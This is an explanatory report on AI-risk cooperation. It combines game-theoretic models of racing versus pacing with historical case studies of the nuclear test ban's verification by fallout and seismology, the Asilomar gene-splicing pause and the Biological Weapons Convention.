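# Which evidence persuades AI companies and governments to cooperate on AI risk, and which organisations can broker it

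## Why rivals find it hard to cooperate, and what evidence can change

Cooperation on AI risk means that companies and governments competing to build artificial intelligence agree to test systems before release, warn one another of accidents, or slow down. The risks include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Many competitors say they would be more careful if their rivals were too. Before agreeing to hold back, a company or government has to believe that the danger is serious enough to justify it and that its rivals will also hold back. Governments have faced this difficulty before, over nuclear tests, biological weapons and the ozone layer.

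### Who would have to agree, and on what

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, make the daily decisions about speed and safety. The leading American ones, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could adopt some common precautions without anyone's permission, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The United States therefore has to take part, and so does China, because each government hopes to turn AI into geopolitical advantage, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out. Other states matter because AI companies can move between countries. *The Role of Cooperation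 in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that rules in one country may set governments competing for the industry without making it any safer. AI is also a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and harmful or military uses, and nobody will readily give up the peaceful ones.

The measures rivals might agree on differ greatly in how much they demand. Sharing incident reports takes little effort. Common tests and outside audits take staff and time, and they may expose secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list several projects that states could share without limiting anyone's capabilities, such as research on safety techniques and ways to prevent misuse. The most demanding measure is pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026)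 asked the industry to do this in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete. Askell and colleagues say a developer "cooperates" when it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and "defects" when it lets that investment fall.

### Five factors that help

In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators set rules, which together limit how far companies neglect safety. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developer cannot either. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought anything. If being first brings an advantage as well, each company gains by reducing its safety work to go faster, which pushes the others to do the same. They all end up in roughly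 the same competitive position, but with riskier systems. Askell and her colleagues admit that being first may not bring an advantage, since late entrants to a market often do better than the first, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

They then name five factors that make cooperation more likely. Trust is each developer's confidence that the others will cooperate. Shared gain is how much everyone benefits when all of them cooperate. Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little if the others are careless. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of European rules against lead solder. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not, because manufacturers had to comply to enter the market. Low advantage means that a defector gains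 little from the others' cooperation, as a maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the standard. Shared loss is how badly everyone fares when nobody cooperates.

Trust is the probability a developer assigns to its rivals cooperating, while the other four factors are payoffs, but trust and payoffs affect each other. When rivals can see that a developer has more to gain from cooperating, they have more reason to expect it to cooperate.

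### The race in numbers

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Two developers each choose to pace or to race. Before counting the risk of disaster, each gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If a disaster happens, each also loses 20, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is zero if both pace, p if one races, and q if both race.

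| What one developer gets | No danger | p = 0.02, q = 0.024 | p = 0.15, q = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other paces | 5 | 4.6 | 2 |
| It paces, the other races | 1 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.52 | −1.6 |

With the small danger, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other paces, it gets 4.6 by racing and 3 by pacing; if the other races, it gets 1.52 by racing and 0.6 by pacing. So both race and get 1.52 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace does little to change it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

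With the larger danger, the best reply to a developer that paces is now to pace, which yields 3, compared with 2 for racing. If the other developer races, racing is still better, at −1.6 compared with −2 for pacing. Each developer therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, and the outcome is stable whether both pace or both race. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their companions.

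If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability t, its expected payoff is 3t − 2(1 − t) from pacing and 2t − 1.6(1 − t) from racing. Pacing has the higher expected payoff when 1.4t exceeds 0.4, or when t is above about 0.286. A developer therefore does best by pacing if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to pace.

Evidence of danger concerns how likely and how bad a harm is. It moves the developers from the third column of the table to the fourth, and until it does, no agreement can hold without some outside penalty. Evidence of compliance concerns whether the other parties keep, or will keep, an agreement, and it changes t. It decides the outcome in the fourth column but is useless in the third, where racing is worth 4.6 and pacing only 3 even if a developer is certain that its rival will pace.

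A higher p can partly make up for less trust. If q stays at 1.2 times p, the trust that pacing requires falls from 74% at p = 0.11 to 29% at p = 0.15 and 9% at p = 0.20. Below p = 0.10 no amount of trust is enough, and above p = 0.25 pacing is best whatever the rival does.

### How far the result holds

Larger models mostly show the same switch from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game as the shared risk grows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers two states racing towards AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. If arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second, and a state that accelerates against a rival that does not raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, accelerating is worth 2. The states are in a prisoner's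 dilemma if the shared cost of a riskier system is below 2, and in a coordination game with two stable outcomes if it is above 2. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar threshold, which is a 10% risk of catastrophe for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the situation a trust dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a laboratory version of the race.

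*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of this problem. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, all-out racing no longer is. In one moderate-risk case, a firm that slows down for a while, while its rival never does, earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. Slowing down therefore earns about 1.5% less, which is enough to keep the firms racing.

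*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that strikes every party alike cancels out when a racer compares going first with being beaten, so the fear of being overtaken wins however large the disaster. In the worked example, this is right when the rival races. The developer then faces a 15% chance of disaster even if it paces, and racing adds three percentage points. The added risk lowers its payoff by 0.6, but racing gains it 1. If racing added nothing to the risk, as Abraham and colleagues assume in their model, no level of danger would make the developer pace against such a rival. But if the rival would pace, the developer's own racing creates the danger, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. The objection is therefore sound for slowing down alone but seems overstated for slowing down together.

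Real rivals are also unequal, so the same evidence of danger can persuade the leader to pause but not the laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two such states. In its harshest setting, the winner gets everything and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. Its formulas then imply that two equal states would each match the other's pause only if losing control were at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state had a 90% chance of winning, it would match a pause however mild the harm from losing control, but the laggard would keep racing unless that ratio were at least about 3.7.

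Rivals cooperate more easily when they will meet again, because they can reward and punish each other. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-off games are too pessimistic about cooperation. But in the model of Abraham and colleagues, the race ends when someone builds the decisive system, so the sooner the parties expect that to happen, the less the threat of retaliation deters them.

### Four questions for evidence

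Parties deciding whether to hold back need to know four things: whether the danger is real, whether it would affect them, whether the others will comply, and whether there is a remedy they can adopt without giving up too much. Each corresponds to a number in the worked example, and one unfavourable answer can be enough to restart the race.

How real the danger is depends on p and q, and evidence about it takes several forms. A capability demonstration is a test or use that shows a system can do something dangerous, without the harm occurring. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. A scientific assessment is a report in which many experts, usually with a mandate from governments, state what is known. Evidence that convinces only one side achieves little. Suppose one developer believes in the 15% risk and the other in the 2% risk. The sceptic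 races whatever happens, and the believer, knowing this, races too. Abraham and colleagues therefore want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the other has understood them.

A real danger can still fall mostly on other people. If a disaster reduced one developer's payoff by 5 instead of 20, a 15% risk would leave it with an expected payoff of 4.25 from racing alone, compared with 3 from pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but a firm that expected to survive, or to pay for only part of the damage, would have less to lose from racing. Evidence that a harm would cross borders or wreck the developer's own business helps show who would bear it, which a general estimate of risk does not.

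The parties to an agreement need verification, meaning measurements, inspections and records that let them check whether everyone is keeping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which reveals who cheated, from enforcement, which makes cheating less rewarding. In the example, enforcement would reduce the lone racer's payoff of 5. Verification is especially difficult for AI because a company's strongest models may exist for some time before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh include such a delay in their model. When the risk is low in that model, no degree of openness makes pacing stable. In a middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short, because otherwise a cheater can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, almost employee-level access inside an AI company, would shorten the delay.

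Cooperation also depends on how much developers give up by pacing. If pacing together brought each developer 1.5 instead of 3, racing alone would again be the better reply, with a payoff of 2 at the same 15% risk. Proof that a safeguard works can therefore encourage cooperation as much as further proof of harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is stable, because firms that keep pace with the research give up less growth. Evidence that winning the race would bring less than expected has a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the others, because they might steal or imitate its models and catch up. When they lower the lone racer's payoff in their table from 4 to 3, equal to the payoff from mutual restraint, racing is no longer the dominant choice.

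Rivals also have good reason to distrust evidence from each other, so they need a broker, an organisation that brings them together, carries information between them or vouches for it. AI safety or security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, can do some of this work. So can the hosts of track two dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts from rival states, often with officials informed of the results. Governments may also set up an incident channel, an agreed way to warn each other of serious AI incidents. These arrangements are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an institute that is expert at measuring a danger may be unable to see what happens inside a foreign rival's laboratories.

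## The nuclear test ban: fallout measurements and seismology

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. They agreed by treaty in 1963 to stop, but continued testing underground for decades. In this case, the evidence of danger was unusually separate from the evidence of compliance. Measurements of fallout convinced the public, and eventually governments, that open-air tests harmed everyone. Detecting hidden underground tests depended on seismology, the study of waves in the ground, and in 1963 the US government was not yet satisfied that it could do this.

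### Fallout

In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, dropped radioactive debris on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One man died and several others fell seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty), Richards and Zavales (1996) trace the argument that followed. Many physicians and biologists warned that fallout would spread around the world and that small doses would add up. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more.

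The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they damaged health. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) points out that the commission's own internal studies raised doubts, especially about the radioactive substance strontium-90. It fell with the rain on pastures, passed through cows into milk, and, because it behaves chemically like calcium, collected in the bones and teeth of children who drank the milk.

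Scientists and physicians in St. Louis asked parents to send in baby teeth so they could measure children's uptake of strontium-90. In 1963, before the treaty passed, they announced that uptake had risen thirty-fold since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The physician Eric Reiss presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty. A larger figure that is often cited cannot have reached President Kennedy or the Senate before the treaty. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that Kennedy and the Senate learned of the findings, but children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969.

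Anyone with a laboratory could repeat such measurements without asking a rival for access. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that researchers in Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Britain and the Nordic countries found the same sharp rise during testing and the same fall after the treaty.

The evidence seems to have influenced leaders mainly through public opinion. In May 1954, President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought a pause in testing might put the Russians in a difficult position.

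Governments could also prevent most fallout without disarming, by testing underground. In September 1957 the United States exploded a small bomb called Rainier deep enough in the Nevada rock to contain all its radioactivity. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. Underground testing made compliance with a test ban much harder to check, however, because a test that leaks no radioactivity can be detected only by the tremor it causes.

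### The Geneva experts

The United States wanted a working control system before it promised to stop testing, while the Soviet Union wanted the promise first and suspected that inspection was a cover for spying. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the practicalities. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but gave way in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with the physicist James Fisk leading the Western side and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov the Soviet one.

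The experts had little difficulty with detecting tests in the air or ocean. A bomb in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and debris that aircraft can collect, and sound carries so well in the ocean that instruments can pick up a small explosion 10,000 kilometres away. To detect underground tests, the experts had to rely on seismic waves, and they had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier.

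The underground problem therefore determined the size of the network. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The Americans wanted to identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions, which they estimated would take 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British group, found a compromise by lowering the target. His 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Each post would need some 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil. Even then, between 20 and 100 tremors a year would remain unexplained and need on-site inspection.

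*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, lists three major Soviet concessions: foreign observers on flights to collect debris, the larger number of posts, and the principle of inspection. Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a system it could cheat. They changed their minds during the bargaining, partly because the Soviets kept pressing for a network that could detect one kiloton, which they would have had little reason to want if they were planning secret tests. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. After a last rush of tests that autumn, all three powers observed a moratorium until September 1961.

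### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The fastest wave from any underground event is the P-wave, which pushes and pulls rock in the direction it travels. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. One clear downward reading therefore shows that the event was an earthquake, and the Geneva experts wanted at least five stations to get a clear reading of each event.

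This "first motion" test could rule out a bomb but could never prove one. Even if every station recorded an upward motion, the ground might have moved downward where there was no station. Small P-waves also emerge so gradually from the background noise that often nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. And anyone could make an upward motion register as downward by swapping a few wires, so the West would not rely on Soviet-run stations.

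A much better method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiators. Earthquakes produce far stronger surface waves than explosions whose P-waves, which travel through the deep Earth, are the same size. Seismologists therefore calculate one magnitude from an event's P-waves and another from its surface waves, and compare the two. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in wave size. An American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong P-waves would have had one of about 6.1. In Nevada the gap averaged 0.8 units, which means that the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times larger.

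Location also helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions, since nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down. Depth, or a position well out to sea, ruled out an explosion for 90% of events above magnitude 4.5, and the comparison of magnitudes classified the rest.

### The estimate falls apart

In January 1959 the Americans returned to Geneva with an analysis of new underground tests in Nevada, which showed that the agreed network would reach its 90% target only at about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like a five-kiloton bomb.

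Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. Scientists from both sides met to discuss it in November 1959, and Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* traces their dispute through the transcripts. Much of the dispute concerned the formula for converting a bomb's yield, Y kilotons, into a seismic magnitude, M. The Americans fitted M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes, arguing that stations at certain distances gave misleadingly weak readings, and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

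The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the argument was about small bombs. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this half-unit difference led the Americans to count 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton bomb, while the Soviets counted 3,000.

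Every scientist sided with his own government, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and no instruction to the Americans to play up the disagreement. The data came from so few explosions that they were consistent with both interpretations.

The Americans also brought a theory of how to cheat. At Teller's suggestion, physicists at the research organisation RAND had studied explosions in large underground cavities. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the cavity is big enough, the rock only flexes and springs back, and the wave is much weaker. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that the signal might shrink by a factor of 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.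 He presented the theory with Hans Bethe, a leading American supporter of a ban. The Soviets were outraged that anyone would spend money on ways to break a treaty, though Bethe's involvement ought to have reassured them that the theory was more than a manoeuvre.

A White House panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed that cavities muffle a blast, though by less than Latter had calculated. But such cavities were hard to dig. In 1962 the Americans budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a bomb of just 0.1 kilotons. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it.

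In hindsight, the American estimates were far too pessimistic. Romney had testified that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at approximately zero. The doubters did have some evidence, though. When the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed in 1961, seismologists calculated its depth as 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under the rules Moscow had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

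### How many inspections?

Seismology alone could not prove a violation, so the negotiators began discussing how many suspicious tremors foreigners would be allowed to investigate on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to August 1962 | 12 to 20, then fewer | None |
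| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

The American position moved partly because the evidence improved. In 1962 researchers found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated earlier. Only 10 to 15 events of that size would go unidentified. If there were twelve, one of them a bomb, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a one in four chance of visiting the right site, and eight visits a two in three chance. Seismologists cannot say whether a one in four chance is enough to deter a government. Richards and Zavales think that the test ban debate has suffered ever since from asking technical experts to answer political questions of this kind.

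Inspectors would also have seen more than evidence of nuclear tests. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society, which Khrushchev feared. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Companies and governments may have similar fears about inspectors in AI data centres.

Scientists outside government offered a way around the problem. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from East and West since 1957, and von Hippel (1989) recalls in *Arms Control Physics* that they sometimes served as an informal back channel between governments. At the London conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, that could record on Soviet soil without resident foreign staff. The Soviet government took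 up the idea that autumn and offered three sites. The Americans thought seven might be enough but would not give up inspections in exchange, and the talks ended on 31 January 1963.

### A ban on what each side could see

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev stopped insisting on a complete ban. According to the Arms Control Association, he said a treaty limited to the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space was feasible because it avoided the question of inspections. Negotiators in Moscow then completed the treaty in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in those three environments, along with any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Its five short articles provide for no inspectors or monitoring network. Each party relied on its own instruments to detect the debris, pressure waves and radio pulses from open-air tests.

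Fallout was one of several motives for a limited test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened American and Soviet leaders. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries, especially China, from getting the bomb. American strategists were also losing interest in very large warheads, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests. Public alarm about fallout was also at a peak. The nuclear powers had carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year, and several scientists warned that radioactive iodine was making milk unsafe. A limited ban would address these concerns with little military disadvantage, because both sides could go on developing weapons underground.

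Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs of Staff an extensive programme of underground tests to win their support for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

The treaty held fairly well. Neither superpower resumed testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign but eventually stopped their atmospheric tests too, China in 1980. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that an understanding between the superpowers spared them public criticism for possible breaches.

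### Seismologists get to work

The underground tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. American funding for the field rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and by the end of the decade monitoring had reached the standard that Washington had wanted in 1963. In 1969 seismologists from ten countries reported that tests of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere in the world, and tests of one to ten kilotons in most regions. After the Cold War, researchers compared recordings from Norway's seismic array, which the United States had paid for, with American and Soviet test records and found that the array had detected every test, according to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute.

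Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would lead nowhere (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed a standing Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva created in July 1976. The group included Americans, Soviets and experts from neutral countries, and it worked by consensus for twenty years. Its job was to specify a monitoring system, while diplomats decided how much certainty a treaty needed. This division of work may be why its members got on much better than the scientists of 1959.

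The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Each station sent a brief summary of every signal and, from the second trial on, full recordings. In the first two trials, experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area analysed the results.

### Americans in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in August 1985. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan. That October Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed inviting a credible third party to check. Von Hippel, an American physicist, looked for one (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019, *Citizen Scientist*). The administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. An international group of parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium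 that the United States had not joined. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which raised $1 million from foundations.

The council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement in May 1986, and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. With Soviet colleagues they set up three stations around the main test site, near Semipalatinsk. The stations' instruments could record high frequencies, which makes it harder to hide a test behind an earthquake. A distant earthquake's waves are strongest at low frequencies, so filtering these out can reveal a nuclear test. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces a Norwegian recording from 1979 in which this filtering reveals a half-kiloton Soviet test.

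In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held their own joint experiment, which concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington accused Moscow of breaking it. The dispute was partly due to differences in rock, since a bomb of a given size makes a bigger seismic signal at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site, than in Nevada. Later research gives the magnitude M of a test with a yield of Y kilotons as M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Semipalatinsk. A lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula, used without a correction, would convert to a yield of about 470 kilotons.

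In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada at close range, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each side could then compare its distant seismic readings with a yield measured at the site. Both countries ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990.

### The 1996 treaty

In October 1992 Congress forced a halt to American testing after a few last tests, and told the government to negotiate a complete ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Its monitoring system includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. The total of 170 happens to match the 1958 plan. Other networks detect sound in the air and the sea and sample the air for radioactive material. In the early 2000s the 50 primary stations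 were on course to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. A bomb of well under a kiloton would produce that magnitude if it exploded in hard rock with no cavity around it. This was better than negotiators in 1960 had expected from all 170 of their planned posts, but they had underrated their plan. Richards and Zavales estimate that the old network, if built, would have detected events down to about magnitude 3.

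The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, had not ratified it as of July 2026, according to von Hippel and colleagues. They judge that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has nevertheless complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but they offered no evidence against Russia, and von Hippel and colleagues consider the seismic evidence against China ambiguous.

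### Did the scientists change policy?

The sequence of events mostly suggests that leaders decided first. Gorbachev stopped testing two months before Velikhov proposed outside monitors. Moscow adopted the black boxes after the Cuban crisis had made both sides more willing to negotiate. In July 1963 the Americans tried to arrange a meeting between their seismologist, Frank Press, and his Soviet counterparts, but were told that they were all away or unavailable. The diplomats then agreed on a treaty that did not need seismology.

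Stories about the Kazakhstan stations portray the scientists as bolder. In von Hippel's version, hardliners in the Soviet leadership objected to the foreigners, and Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov said that he had talked to Gorbachev and the chief of the general staff beforehand and had permission. Both versions come from Velikhov, who told von Hippel the story. They may both be true, if Gorbachev agreed and then wavered, but the joke is weak evidence of the scientists' boldness.

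The project's influence is easier to see in Washington. Reagan ignored it, but in August 1986, weeks after the first recordings reached Congress, the House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. The Senate took another six years to agree. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, which must have made it easier to stop testing. Amramina and Pilipenko go further in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the private project, and credit it with restarting the official talks. That seems plausible for the dispute over yields, though the governments still ran their own experiment before they ratified anything.

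Pugwash itself achieved less on the test ban, where its best idea, the black box, led to no agreement in 1963. It may have had more influence on missile defence. American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that such systems would not work against a determined adversary, and the superpowers limited them by treaty in 1972. Pugwash's contribution to that treaty is uncertain, however, because eight years had passed and other people were making the same argument.

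The official experts of 1958 probably had the clearest effect, since their report gave Eisenhower grounds for the moratorium he offered the next day. He was already inclined towards one, though the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it. Gorbachev, too, had hardliners to overcome when the seismologists arrived.

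## Biology: gene splicing, the biological weapons ban and mirror life

Unlike the seismologists who advised on a test ban, biologists have twice agreed to give up experiments that some of them wanted to do. In 1974 they paused certain kinds of gene splicing, and since 2024 many have opposed creating mirror-image bacteria, although neither had harmed anyone. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban for about two decades.

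### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg could not rule out that the bacteria would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

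By 1973 new methods had made splicing easy enough for many laboratories. In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and splicing DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They admitted that the danger was only a possibility, but several of them led the field and were holding back their own work. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied.

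About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates took opposite sides, and Campos says the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. They eventually agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments had to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules along these lines in June 1976.

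A hypothetical danger was enough to persuade scientists to pause because the pause required little of them. It covered only some experiments, and within seven months scientists had agreed on terms for ending it. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders, which could withdraw their grants. Scientists also had little reason to cheat, since they had to publish an experiment to get credit for it.

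The rules then loosened as researchers tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that splicing was very unlikely to turn that strain into one that could cause an epidemic. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave them to mice, the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, after which most experiments needed few special precautions. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

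Genentech, the first major gene-splicing company, opened in 1976, but the NIH rules bound only institutions that took NIH grants. Congress considered several bills to cover companies but passed none. Most companies followed the rules voluntarily, which became easier as the rules loosened. Even so, the race to make insulin strained the system. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. Genentech and its partners chose to build their insulin genes chemically, partly because the rules hardly restricted synthetic DNA.

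Asilomar is weak evidence that frontier developers would pause over a hypothetical danger. The biologists paused before most of them had investors or products, and a few funders could enforce the rules. Frontier developers already have both, and they do not have to publish what they build.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after a government review. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had argued that the United States gained little from such weapons because it already had nuclear ones. He also argued that developing biological weapons further would only show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended giving up biological weapons. Nixon told the public that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially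 uncontrollable consequences". On this reasoning, renouncing them served American interests whatever the Soviet Union did, so Nixon did not wait for a treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents without a peaceful justification. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

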